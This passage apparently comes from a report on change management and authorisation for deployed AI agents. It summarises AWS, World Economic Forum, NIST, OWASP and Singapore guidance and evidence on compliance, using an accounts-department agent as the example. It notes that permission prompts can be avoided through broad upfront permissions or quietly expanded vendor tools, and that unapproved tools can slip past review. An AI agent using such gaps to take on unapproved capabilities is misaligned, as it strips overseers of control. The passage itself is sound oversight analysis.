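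Developers can also avoid the prompt by requesting broad permissions at the start. An MCP vendor could similarly launch a general "manage customers" tool and later make it send messages, though OpenAI's requirement for separate tools makes this harder. Leaving the decision to an administrator should help with inattention, because one person can review the change carefully for everyone, but the administrator has to be told about the change.

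### Guidance for organisations that deploy agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the most practical advice on sorting changes. Its *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* recommends classifying each change by technical scope and business impact. The technical scope might be a prompt update or a change of tool, model or architecture. The business impact ranges from none, through a minor adjustment and a significant process change, to an effect on compliance with rules or laws. Together, scope and impact determine who approves the change and how much testing and documentation it needs.

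AWS leaves each organisation to fill in the details. For the accounts agent, the classification might be:

| Change | Technical scope | Business impact |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice skill | Prompt and tool | Minor adjustment |
| "Send message" tool | Tool | Affects compliance, as customers' data could leave |
| Reconciliation script | Tool | Minor adjustment |
| Edit to approval settings | No obvious category | Affects compliance, as payments could go out unchecked |

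The second column would be misleading on its own because it groups the script with the messaging tool and has no clear place for the settings edit. Business impact separates the changes much better, which supports AWS's argument that engineers shouldn't be the only ones classifying them. In AWS's examples, a wording change with no business impact moves through quickly, while a new tool with consequences for compliance gets the full review.

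AWS also recommends checking periodically, perhaps every quarter, that an agent still fits the business. For example, a department might change its policy on late payments without updating the agent, which would then follow the old policy. To prevent this, AWS suggests recording which business processes each agent serves and notifying the agent's owner when one of those processes changes. Most significance tests start from a change to the agent, so they would miss a change in the business policy.

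The process depends on somebody submitting a request, which nobody would do for the reconciliation script or the vendor's new tool. AWS warns that teams will bypass a process that is too slow, but an agent may bypass it because nobody has connected the process to the harness.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, focuses on responsibility. It proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow. The profile records the agent's purpose, authority and controls, the evidence behind the decision to authorise it, who is accountable, and how often they must reauthorise it. Every deployment needs a named owner to approve "material changes in capability, access or context".

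The accounts agent's profile would distinguish what the agent is able to do from what it is authorized to do. If the agent gained the messaging tool, it could write to customers, but it would not be authorized to do so until the named owner changed the profile. The harness would have to enforce this, because otherwise the profile would only describe what the department wanted.

The playbook treats several cooperating agents as one system for authorisation, even if the mix of agents changes. The profile must describe their combined access and the limits on the whole system. This makes it harder to approve the accounts agent and the sales agent separately while overlooking the folder they share. Under another Forum rule, an agent that staff build informally should enter the formal process once it interacts with company systems, operates across teams or takes actions with significant consequences.

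Other guidance mostly adapts familiar security practices. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its existing security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. That December, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, including compromised tools and plugins. Its advice includes identifying approved tools by their hashes and introducing changes in stages. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, recommends limiting agents' tools and access, requiring human approval at important points, and continuing to monitor agents after a gradual release. These documents are voluntary for most companies, so the department would have to turn them into its own rules.

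### Evidence that organisations follow the rules

Published rules show what companies intend, but there is much less evidence of what they do. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by a group of academic researchers, examined public information about 30 agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers may run tests they don't publish, so these counts measure only disclosure. The index also doesn't measure how often anyone repeats the tests after an agent gains a tool.

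Evidence about the organisations that use agents is weaker still. The World Economic Forum's playbook, based on workshops, meetings and interviews, concludes that organisations often have no consistent way to determine what an agent is authorised to do. Microsoft states that administrators at large companies typically cannot see which tools their company's self-built MCP servers offer. Neither source gives a figure, and Microsoft was introducing a product to solve the problem it described. Anthropic's figures on bypassed permission prompts are firmer evidence, but they concern approval of single actions, not lasting changes.

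Microsoft's guidance on approval policies also lists three ways servers can enter a company without coordination: as new servers in Microsoft's own catalogue, as servers from outside suppliers, and as servers built by the company's developers. An approval policy that covered only purchases from suppliers would miss two of the three.

A company can measure its own compliance by comparing the tools its agents have with the tools somebody approved. AWS recommends tracking the number of changes and the time each approval takes, but those figures cover only changes that entered the process, so a company has to count unapproved tools by checking the running agents. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its security product Defender would start to show which MCP servers each agent uses and which cloud resources that agent's identities can reach. If the accounts department had such an inventory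 and found "send message" on all 200 agents but no record of approval, it would know that its process had failed.
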